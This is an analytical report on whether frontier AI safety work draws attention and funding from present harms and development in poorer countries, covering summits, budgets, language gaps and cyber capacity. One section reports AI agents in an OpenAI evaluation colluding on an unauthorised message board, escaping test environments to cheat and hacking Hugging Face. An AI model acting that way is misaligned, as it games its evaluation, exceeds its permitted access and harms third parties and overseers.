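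Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they chose the messages. Differently worded warnings might have done better. Still, the result suggests that present harms usually draw more of the American public's attention than catastrophic risk when the two compete. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low since 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

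Data from the first year of the dispute support the same conclusion. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) compares Google searches for existential risk with searches for current harms and for the people and organisations that work on them. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation after existential risk became news, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation. AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

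Rising interest in AI generally could have produced these increases, so Erich Grunewald also estimated the effect of interest in existential risk separately. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with 0.3 standard deviations less interest in copyright and 0.1 less in AI ethics, but 0.3 more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. Grunewald calls this weak evidence because unmeasured events could have influenced interest in both existential risk and the other topics. Grunewald also discloses working in AI governance and being closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

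### What governments put on the agenda

Ministers probably do not follow public opinion closely on AI, so findings about public concern cannot settle whether frontier risk draws government attention and money from other needs. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the survey, note that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when voters give a subject low priority. A few advisers, donors and lobbyists can then shift a government's priorities without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The review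 also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

Crowding out should be easiest to see at a summit, because the number of sessions is fixed. Grunewald found some crowding out at the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The British organisers had explained that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to wider social harms. Grunewald thinks this is reasonable, because environmental summits also tend to discuss climate change and leave litter to local government. But the explanation works only for countries that have domestic processes for these harms, such as a data protection authority that can handle algorithmic discrimination.

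American policy in the same months showed less crowding out. President Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement and still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. That year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Grunewald took this as evidence that concern about existential risk had not displaced present harms from the American agenda.

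By 2026 the balance at summits had shifted, and the series that began as the AI Safety Summit met in New Delhi as the AI Impact Summit. Orembo reports that scientists at the Global Dialogue warned about frontier models that can deceive people, while most governments from the Global South spoke about power and capacity. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when a few actors control AI infrastructure, they also control the evidence about its risks. These governments had time to speak, but the safety session was about making national frameworks compatible and did not discuss which harms count as safety problems.

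Orembo's criticism therefore fits the safety institutes better than recent summits. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, features two studies on its website. One found that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the cyber capabilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The other used large experiments to study how AI persuades people. Persuasion is also a present concern, so the institute does not work only on catastrophes. But both studies examine what a model can do, and neither method would detect a lender's system that shuts out market traders in Nairobi.

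Southern campaigners from the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance told the Global Dialogue, in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), that the many AI summits had failed to tackle corporate power and the extraction of labour, minerals, energy and water from the South. Their five demands include investment in public computing power and a principle from climate diplomacy under which countries share a duty but carry different burdens. None of the demands is about catastrophic risk, so dropping every summit session on extinction could still leave these campaigners dissatisfied.

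### Money

Money is easier to measure than attention, although the spending categories are not clear-cut. In October 2025, the British science department planned to cut the AI Security Institute's budget slightly and then hold it level until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). A year later, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million, equal to two years of that planned budget (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The additional money was part of a package of about £600 million, according to Reuters (*UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026).

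The equivalent American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the standards agency NIST and is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million and the request for the next year at $28 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. The purposes of the requested increase include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also worldwide adoption of American AI and American dominance over foreign competitors, which are not safety work in the ordinary sense.

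Charitable donors spend more on AI safety than either institute does. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main donors, and the table below adds up spending by four of them: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic. The total may count some grants twice because funders also give to one another.

For comparison, the table includes public funding for domestic AI, taken from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* and Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the capital spending of the largest cloud computing companies, much of which pays for AI data centres.

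| Spending | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, planned | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute, additional | £120m | announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| US testing centre (CAISI) | $11m; $28m requested | fiscal 2026; fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| Four philanthropic funders of AI safety | $490m; $1.7bn expected | 2025; 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
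| UK public research funding for AI | £1.6bn, or £400m a year | 2026 to 2030 | UK government |
| US pledge for AI in scientific research | $5bn | July 2026 | Kovac |
| Donor spending on AI capacity building in poorer countries | no consolidated total | – | – |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies | $416bn; $777bn, partly estimated | 2025; 2026 | Vanguard |

Without a total for donor spending, nobody on either side of the debate can show whether money for capacity building fell as safety budgets rose. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building might eventually provide one figure to track.

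Whether safety money would otherwise have gone to development depends on its source. The British package came from a national budget, and ministers justified it by citing threats to Britain. Besides the money for the institute, it included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The same announcement included another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. If ministers had dropped the safety items, the money would most likely have gone to other British priorities.

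AI testing competes with other science for money inside one American agency, NIST. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would give CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, $17 million more while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about $115 million. The increase could account for at most 15% of that cut, and all of the programmes are American.

The two priorities are most likely to compete in philanthropy, because some funders support both AI safety and the world's poorest people. Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. It has also increased its support for GiveWell, which recommends charities that help people in poor countries, and set aside $175 million for it in 2026 after governments cut aid. According to a newer edition of the funder bulletin, published by the grants platform Manifund, Coefficient also donates company stakes to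 the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy work could affect. It expects these donations to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although the value of the shares is uncertain.

Giving to both AI safety and health has grown. This does not prove that the two are independent, since Coefficient could have put the whole increase into health. A donor who considers malaria the better cause can fairly say that AI safety has taken money from it. But buying malaria nets does not build AI capacity, and a funder with no interest in AI safety might well give nothing for computing power in Africa either.

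Much of the new safety money also comes from the AI boom. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to safety in 2025 and was expected to give $250 million in 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion for charitable purposes, according to the technology news site TNW. If they gave away 10% a year, a tenth of that $37 billion would be $3.7 billion, more than twice what the four safety funders expect to spend in 2026. These new donors' decisions could therefore matter more to the development agenda than any cut to existing safety budgets. TNW also warns that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny.

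Companies contribute AI services as well as cash, and the services could compete more directly with development needs. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI had earlier put £5.6 million into a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI act as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That cash is very unlikely to have gone to foreign aid otherwise. Credits, however, use computing capacity that poorer countries also want, and a company could offer the same credits to universities in Accra or Dhaka.

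All of this is small compared with commercial spending. The expected philanthropic total for 2026, the British institute's planned budget and extra money, and the American centre's budget add up to a little under $2 billion. That is about 0.25% of what the large cloud companies are spending on capital projects, or less than one day's worth. The comparison leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety research, but it suggests that commercial investment has a far greater effect than safety grants on where chips, electricity and engineers go.

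But the diversion argument can hold even if safety spending is small by the standards of cloud companies. A philanthropist could have funded clinics with the money for a safety grant, whereas private investors would not have spent the $777 billion that way. Two billion dollars would also do a lot in countries where a few specialists handle all AI policy. It is harder to find a donor who would have given the money to these needs instead of AI safety.

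### The burden on small ministries

The strongest argument that frontier risk draws resources from other needs concerns specialists' time. A rich government can hire a separate team for each international process, but a small one often has to send the people who are also drafting its data protection law. In 2026, an official who followed only the main gatherings would have prepared for meetings in New Delhi in February, Geneva in July, New York in September and Bridgetown in November. The network of safety institutes and regional bodies adds to this work.

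Taking part in a gathering requires the same amount of staff time from a small country as from a large one, but the small country has far fewer specialists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each gathering takes six weeks of one specialist's time for preparation, travel and follow-up. Four gatherings would then take 24 weeks. A ministry with five specialists who each work 45 weeks a year would lose about 11% of their time, while a ministry with 100 would lose about 0.5%.

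A conference on AI for agriculture takes a delegate away from other work just as much as one on biological weapons does. The burden therefore comes more from the number of processes than from frontier risk, and development-first forums add to it. Frontier risk work takes more away from other needs when it requires scarcer skills. For example, someone who can judge the cyber capabilities of a new model could otherwise be running the national team that responds to attacks on hospitals.

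Staying away also has drawbacks. Orembo expects the small secretariat of the Global Dialogue to rely on background work by participants between meetings, which would favour governments and organisations with staff to spare. Countries outside the network of safety institutes lose the chance to test foreign systems and to influence what the institutes study. Kenya has joined the network and set up a scheme in which its communications regulator supervises new uses of AI, but Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

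She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. Africa has 54 countries with very different capacities, and she considers it unrealistic to build an advanced testing body in each. A shared institute would spread the cost of scarce experts and could test systems in African languages. Unlike a laboratory that worked only on frontier risk, it would serve both agendas with the same staff. But it would have to recruit from ministries and universities that are already short of experts, so it could worsen the shortage for a few years unless donors also paid for training.

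Small countries cannot leave testing to the largest power. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes the American centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. A ministry in Lusaka that hoped to save staff time by using American test results would therefore find no new ones. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

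### Whether the danger is still speculative

Many versions of the diversion argument assume that present harms are real while catastrophic risk is speculative. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

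On 8 July, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Activity declined from 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. They seem to have taken part mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

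METR's inquiry had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost apart from omissions noted in the text. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

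The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed incidents like this attack, with agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

AI systems have now acted together against their developers' instructions, so critics can no longer call that risk a thought experiment. The break-in also had a real victim, which makes it both a frontier risk and a present harm, two categories that the diversion argument separates. Any government that considers cybercrime a current problem has reason to treat this as one too.

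The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents wanted a passing score, the attack lasted days, and nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone was physically hurt. Someone who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% before July might reasonably raise that estimate, but the incident does not show by how much. It also does not reduce present harms, such as those from a mistranslated prescription. Critics can still argue that present harms affect more people and that governments should act on them first, but they now have to compare how many people each danger affects and how bad it could become.

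The incidents seem to have affected budgets. In October 2025, after more than two years of public warnings about extinction, DSIT planned only enough money to keep the British institute's existing work going. The additional £120 million came a year later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the increase amid growing concern about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The timing does not prove that the incidents caused the increase, but it suggests that a visible failure may bring funding faster than warnings do. If so, the harms that Orembo describes are at a disadvantage, because scattered loan refusals and wrong translations rarely add up to a single event that a finance minister has to answer for.

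## Whether safety is a precondition for sharing AI's benefits

A wrong translation on a prescription may be too small an event to move a budget, but the patient who receives it gets no benefit from AI. Cases like this lend support to the precondition argument, which can mean any of four things:

- A catastrophe would destroy AI's benefits for everyone.
- Imported systems that fail or are unsafe in local languages deliver little.
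- People and institutions adopt only what they trust.
- Harm from AI crosses borders and reaches the countries least able to respond.

Safety is not literally a precondition for sharing AI's benefits, because people can benefit from AI before it is safe. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). That was months before governments met at Bletchley to discuss safety, and most of those users presumably benefited. A weaker claim worth testing is that safety work raises the value of AI to poorer countries by more than it costs them.

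### A catastrophe would end the benefits

If AI killed everyone or permanently ruined civilisation, there would be no benefits left to share. The disagreement is over how likely that is. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

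In September the panel, whose 40 members come from all regions, examined the break-in at Hugging Face. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in a real system that summer. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

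Even someone who finds the danger very serious can draw only a limited conclusion about access, because the danger comes from building and running the most capable systems. A clinic in Malawi that uses a small model to read chest X-rays adds practically nothing to it. A government could therefore accept this version of the claim in full, call for strict control of frontier AI with safety as a precondition for the next generation of models, and still want existing tools in every district hospital next year.

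The claim also does little to establish who should do the work. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would gain as much per person from safer frontier models as the United States would. But it has no frontier laboratory to inspect, and its spending would hardly change the risk. Every small country is in the same position, so each has a reason to leave the work to others even if all of them believe their future depends on it.

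### Imported systems and local languages

The evidence for the second version is about ordinary use. According to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, leading models work well in only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages, because the others are underrepresented in the data, tools and tests that developers use.

The UN panel addressed the problem in its second brief, on capacity building, published the day before the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. It found large gaps in performance in many languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports that users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. The affected languages include African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica.

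Poor performance and weak protections are separate faults. The first gives people bad answers to honest questions, and the second makes it more likely that someone who asks for something dangerous will get it.

A health tool that is useful in one language can be harmful in another where it is less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer brings one unit of benefit and a wrong one does nine units of harm. The tool is then worth using only if it is right more than 90% of the time. At 95% accuracy in English, 100 answers bring 95 units of benefit and 45 of harm, a net gain of 50. At 85% accuracy in another language, 100 answers bring 85 units of benefit and 135 of harm, a net loss of 50.

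A developer who tests mostly in English can easily miss unsafe answers in other languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of questions in English and 8% in a local language. If nine in ten test questions are in English, the overall rate is 1.7%, which might look acceptable. In a clinic where nine in ten questions are in the local language, the rate is 7.3%.

Weak protections in one language expose people everywhere, because an attacker anywhere can have a dangerous request translated into the language where a model's protections are weakest. Frontier companies therefore have a selfish reason to pay speakers of small languages to look for these weaknesses. This work belongs to both the frontier-risk agenda and the development agenda.

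Few countries can do that work now. According to Onmanorama (2026), the UN panel found in its July report that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that computing power, evaluation skills and language data are concentrated mainly in the places that build AI. The November brief gave a more hopeful account of what countries could do. A country can use existing systems, adapt models that anyone may download, or build its own, and it can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel considered data the most reusable investment and the least funded, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports.

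Imported AI systems can be poorly suited to the places that use them in ways other than language. Based on experience in Bangladesh, the World Bank judges that algorithms that use mobile phone data to find poor people who need assistance are not yet a solution. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Few AI health tools have been evaluated well enough to justify using them on a large scale.

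This version of the claim therefore has good support, but much of what it describes is poor quality, which is a broader problem than danger. A farming app that cannot understand Wolof may harm nobody. Making it useful requires collecting speech, paying native speakers and testing the results, all of which would be part of the development agenda even without concerns about safety.

### Trust and adoption

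Diplomats who met in February 2026 said that trust enables adoption and does not hold back innovation, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). This is plausible, since a hospital director who has seen one diagnostic tool fail will hesitate to buy another. But distrust does not seem to be the main thing keeping AI out of poorer countries.

The World Bank found that lack of information and lack of finance are the biggest reasons businesses do not adopt AI or expand their use of it. Governments in developing countries mostly name skills and connectivity as obstacles to using AI in frontline services, and data as the obstacle in back-office work. Adoption by firms in developing countries has nevertheless risen sharply and now matches the American rate, although the gaps are wider for more complex uses.

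Staff of the UN Development Programme, which works with more than 170 countries, said at a UN session on the AI divide that AI is already entering countries through government purchasing and outside vendors faster than institutions can keep up (United Nations, 2026). A nurse whose ministry has bought a triage system may have to use it whether she trusts it or not.

People in many of these countries also already trust AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) collects several surveys showing this. In one from 2023, people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the Global North did, and Brazilians' trust in AI was much higher than their understanding of it. The surveys are a few years old, and they measure attitudes, which may not predict what people buy or use. Still, they give some reason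 to doubt that distrust is what keeps poor countries from using AI.

Abungu and colleagues see this trust as a weakness, because trusting people are easier to manipulate. If they are right, the reason safety matters is nearly the opposite of the one the diplomats gave. A mother who believes wrong advice about her child's dose is worse off than one who ignores it. An honest test of a bad product should lead fewer people to use it, and those who avoid it would be better off. Adoption is therefore a poor measure of whether safety work has succeeded.

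Farming may be an exception. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), distrust, risk aversion and failures in the markets farmers depend on have long slowed the spread of new agricultural technology, and AI advice faces the same resistance. A farmer who follows bad planting advice can lose a season's income and may have to wait until the next season to try again. Evidence that a system works locally is probably most useful for decisions like this one, where a mistake is expensive and slow to undo.

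### Harm that crosses borders

Global Issues reported that Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that the models may be developed in a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, which are the best-known evidence for this version of the claim. These teams take reports of cyberattacks, warn others who may be at risk and help victims recover.

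High-income countries have about twice as many people as low-income countries, so the gap per person is roughly 40 to one, not 83 to one. There are only about 90 high-income countries, so most of their 500 teams cannot be national ones and probably belong to companies, banks, universities and agencies. World Bank experts say that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. That would be five national teams among about 25 countries, close to Gill's six. Together, these figures suggest that four in five of the poorest countries have no working national team, and that their hospitals and banks rarely have their own.

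A cyberattack can be very expensive for a country. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, and the damage came to about 2.4% of annual GDP. The attack happened before AI agents could take part in such operations, so it shows how much a country can lose but not how much AI adds to the danger.

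A finance minister would also need to know how often such attacks happen and how much a response team helps. If the yearly chance of an attack were 5% and a team halved the damage, the team would save an average of 0.06% of GDP a year, or $6 million in a country with a GDP of $10 billion. Both assumptions are invented, but a small team could be worth its cost even if they are several times too high.

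Some poorer countries have built national cyber security teams with outside help. The World Bank helped 64 countries with the basics of cyber security between 2014 and 2024. In Ghana, it helped set up a national team and a contact point for reporting cybercrime, which people have used more than 50,000 times, according to the World Bank (2025). *Trust by Design* (World Bank, 2026) lists national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic. Of these countries, only Sierra Leone is low-income, so the count of six leaves out most of the progress. The number of reports in Ghana measures demand for help, not how many attacks the team stopped or how much money victims recovered.

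Unlike the other three, this version does not depend on sharing AI. A country whose ministries use no AI can still lose its payment system to an AI agent that someone else built. It therefore has reason to want protection at home and testing where AI is developed, whether or not AI's benefits are shared.

Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made related demands at Bridgetown. Asked whether a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also wanted any sale of an AI model to her government to include the right to switch it off, allAfrica reports. The switch would protect Barbados from a faulty product but not from an agent that attacked from abroad, where only the demand for payment would apply.

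### The argument that the trade-off is false

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that poorer countries do not have to choose between safety and innovation. These countries have less to fall back on when a technology fails, but they also feel a need to adopt AI quickly, before the gap with rich countries widens. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that investing in safety and security reduces the damage from failures, gives users confidence and offers investors predictable rules. They add that taking part in international work on safety gives poorer countries more say over it.

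Wiaterek and colleagues draw their cases from other technologies. They use the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, to show what happens when a country imports technology without enough attention to local risks, such as a shortage of engineers or a dangerous natural environment. By contrast, they say, the International Atomic Energy Agency builds safety into its programmes for transferring nuclear technology. They cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, as a success whose security and institutional backing reassured users. They also praise India for building safeguards into its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for services such as identity and payments, and for promoting this model abroad.

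The essay gives each case only a few sentences and does not compare any of them with what would have happened otherwise. Bataan is the hardest to interpret. Politics, debt or corruption can keep a plant closed, as can poor siting, and the essay does not separate these causes. It also does not say what a safer design would have cost, or whether the Philippines would then have got its electricity. An opponent of strict regulation could use the same plant as an example of what a country loses by leaving a finished technology switched off.

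M-PESA is a better example of safety and development supporting each other, since people are unlikely to keep money in a service that loses it. But a large phone network and a shortage of bank branches would also help explain its growth, and Wiaterek and colleagues do not estimate how much security contributed. They write that M-PESA transformed Kenya's economy, but Rethink Priorities found a more modest effect. It concluded that M-PESA reduced poverty and helped households through bad times, but that the evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy was considerably weaker.

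Technology can also spread quickly without adequate safeguards. In Myanmar, the share of people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, as Abungu and colleagues recount. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but also platforms that spread hate speech and worsened ethnic violence. Safety was not a precondition for adoption there, but the lack of safeguards harmed the victims of that violence.

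The cases therefore illustrate how safety and development can support each other, but do not prove that they do. A health ministry could test this directly without much difficulty. It could introduce the same AI tool in all its districts and randomly choose half to also receive local testing and a channel for reporting errors. If use of the tool and patients' health both improved more in those districts, and by enough to justify the added cost, the ministry would have evidence that safety measures help people benefit from AI.

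Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) go further in the shorter academic version, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, and say that safety and security are not trade-offs for development. This is too strong, because complementary priorities can still compete for the same officials. Wiaterek and Perlo also suggest, without a model to support it, that investing in safety now could bring significant growth, perhaps exponential in extreme scenarios.

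Their argument is also easier to make because they define safety broadly, to include everything from catastrophic misuse to bias and labour market disruption, and add security, the protection of AI models themselves. A good case for protecting government computers then counts as a case for "safety and security", although it doesn't show that Kenya should pay to test frontier models for biological risks. All three authors work on AI policy, two of them at centres devoted to AI safety or security, so they may be more inclined than a health minister to see safety as a precondition for everything else.

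Wiaterek and Perlo's recommendations are more careful than their slogan. They advise poorer countries not to copy the research of existing safety institutes. They want better measures of AI's effect on informal work, tests suited to local cultures and languages, and regional bodies, such as the African AI Council, that pool scarce scientists and speak for their members on catastrophic risks.

### Why the most capable systems matter to poorer countries

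Abungu and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, focus on frontier AI. They define highly capable AI as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and in 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that general concern about AI is not enough, because these systems would harm many countries of the Global South through weaknesses they share: fragile institutions, economies built on cheap labour, recurring wars, high trust in technology and cultures with little global influence.

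They give six reasons for concern. The last column of the table, added for this report, indicates whether the danger would go away if a model reliably did what its owner wanted, which is a central aim of much technical safety research.

| Reason for concern | How it would happen | Would reliable control by the owner prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher economy | Rich countries automate work that they now send abroad | No |
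| More damaging wars | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons reach more governments and armed groups | Only accidents |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | AI agents watch, censor and threaten opponents without rest | No; it would help the ruler |
| Manipulation | Systems use personal information and humanlike conversation to change people's beliefs | Only where the owner does not intend it |
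| Cultural subordination | AI spreads the outlook of the societies that build it | Very little |
| Loss of control | Systems act against human values, with deaths up to human extinction | Yes |

Most of these dangers would remain even if companies could fully control their AI systems. A call centre in Manila can lose its contracts to an AI system that works as intended. The work of Abungu and colleagues therefore gives poorer countries strong reasons to care about frontier AI, but weaker reasons to think that laboratory testing would protect them from it.

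The economic reason has the most evidence on both sides. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that generative AI so far puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It also reports that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. Abungu and colleagues are concerned with trade and with more capable systems, including robots that could replace factory workers, so these findings do not refute them. A country where AI can do few jobs could still suffer when its customers abroad automate. But the losses Abungu and colleagues feared have not yet appeared in these overall figures.

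On war, they answer the objection that armed groups in poor countries could not obtain such systems. Foreign powers already supply drones to factions in conflicts such as Sudan's, and armed groups can also adapt commercial products, buy from smugglers, or wait for prices to fall. But their argument depends partly on how much better the new weapons would be than those already on the market, which is hard to estimate.

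Rethink Priorities gives a further reason to worry about authoritarian rule. Some rulers have delivered growth because they needed public support and productive workers. If AI makes surveillance cheaper and labour less necessary, they can stay in power without delivering much. Development money spent on AI for such a government could then leave its citizens worse off, even if every system passed its safety tests. To share AI's benefits, the country would first need a court or a newspaper that can restrain the people who own the system.

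### "Safety first, access later"

An official who calls safety a precondition may only want a hospital tool to work, but another could use the same word to keep the hospital from getting it. Once safety becomes a condition of access, whoever certifies safety also controls access, and most countries could not meet a demanding standard soon. Diplomats at the February meeting noted that complicated compliance rules could shut out small firms and start-ups. A six-person company in Kigali may give up on forms that a large foreign vendor can hire lawyers to fill in.

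A country that postpones its own AI work until it has a full safety system could also find fewer models that it is free to adapt. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new AI models that are open has been falling since 2020.

Supporters of the precondition claim reply that the two priorities can proceed together, and the UN panel takes this position in its November brief. The panel wants effective guardrails for frontier models before and during their use, while countries build skills, develop models in their own languages and adopt narrower systems for particular tasks. According to Xinhua, countries could avoid many of the risks this way and still prepare to share in the benefits. The condition would then apply to the companies that create the largest risks, and not to narrow tools such as a crop-disease app.

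This answers the objection for narrow tools and for many open models, but less well for uses that need frontier models. If the best tutor or medical adviser runs on a frontier model, requiring guardrails "before" deployment means a wait. Export controls and restricted releases raise the same problem more acutely. Whether the wait is temporary depends on details that the word "precondition" leaves open, such as who sets the standard, whether it has a deadline, and who helps a country meet it.

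Some critics also object to making AI adoption a condition for development. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the UN does this, and that it threatens to deepen the Global South's reliance on infrastructure from the North. If AI is not essential to a particular goal, a country does not have to choose between unsafe access to AI and no progress, because it could pursue the goal in other ways, such as training more nurses.

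### What delay costs

The World Bank hopes AI can deliver a century's development in a decade and calls for swift action, which on its face means that every month of caution does great harm. The shortage of radiologists is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and AI that reads scans could reach patients who would otherwise never see a specialist. Text-message weather services have raised harvests by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to earlier research by Rethink Priorities. AI forecasts could improve on these services, so farmers who have to wait for them may lose part of a crop.

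But the benefits the World Bank hopes for also depend on reliable power, connectivity, skills and sound institutions, and the lack of these causes most of the delay today. If a clinic will not have electricity until next year, the ministry can run a three-month safety test in the meantime without causing any deaths through delay.

Where everything else is ready, the choice depends on how likely the tool is to be harmful and how quickly anyone would notice. Suppose that a diagnostic tool saves 1,000 lives a year if it works locally and costs 500 a year if it does not, and that a test would reveal which is the case. Testing for t years loses 1,000 × t lives if the tool is good. Skipping the test loses 500 lives for each year that a bad tool stays in use. With q as the chance that the tool is bad and H as the number of lives lost before someone withdraws it, testing first saves more lives when

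q × H > (1 − q) × 1,000 × t.

The table shows how likely a bad tool must be before the test is worth the wait. The numbers are again invented.

| Length of test | A bad tool would go unnoticed for two years (H = 1,000) | Staff would notice after six months (H = 250) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 25% |
| 3 months | 20% | 50% |
| 6 months | 33% | 67% |

A ministry that sees even a one-in-ten chance that a tool will fail should accept a month of testing if nobody would otherwise notice the problem. Six months of testing is justified only if the ministry has serious doubts about the tool. Building a good system for reporting errors after release improves safety and shortens the wait as much as a faster test does, because a ministry can safely start using a tool sooner if staff catch errors early.

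A ministry can also start in a few districts and expand as results come in, which loses fewer lives than making everyone wait. The calculation does not apply to irreversible harm. If a mistake with a frontier model could not be corrected, nobody would get the chance to notice it after six months and withdraw the system, so even a very small risk could justify a long test.

Few studies measure AI's effect on patients, so usually no one can know whether delaying a tool would lead to thousands of deaths or whether the tool is too dangerous to use. A trial would provide evidence on both questions, and a development agency would want this kind of safety work anyway.

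### Who decides what counts as safe

Companies conduct many safety assessments of their own products, according to UN News (2026). Their engineers know the systems best, and companies have an interest in avoiding scandals. But they also decide which harms to look for, and they can leave out deployment risks such as those of Orembo's credit-scoring system.

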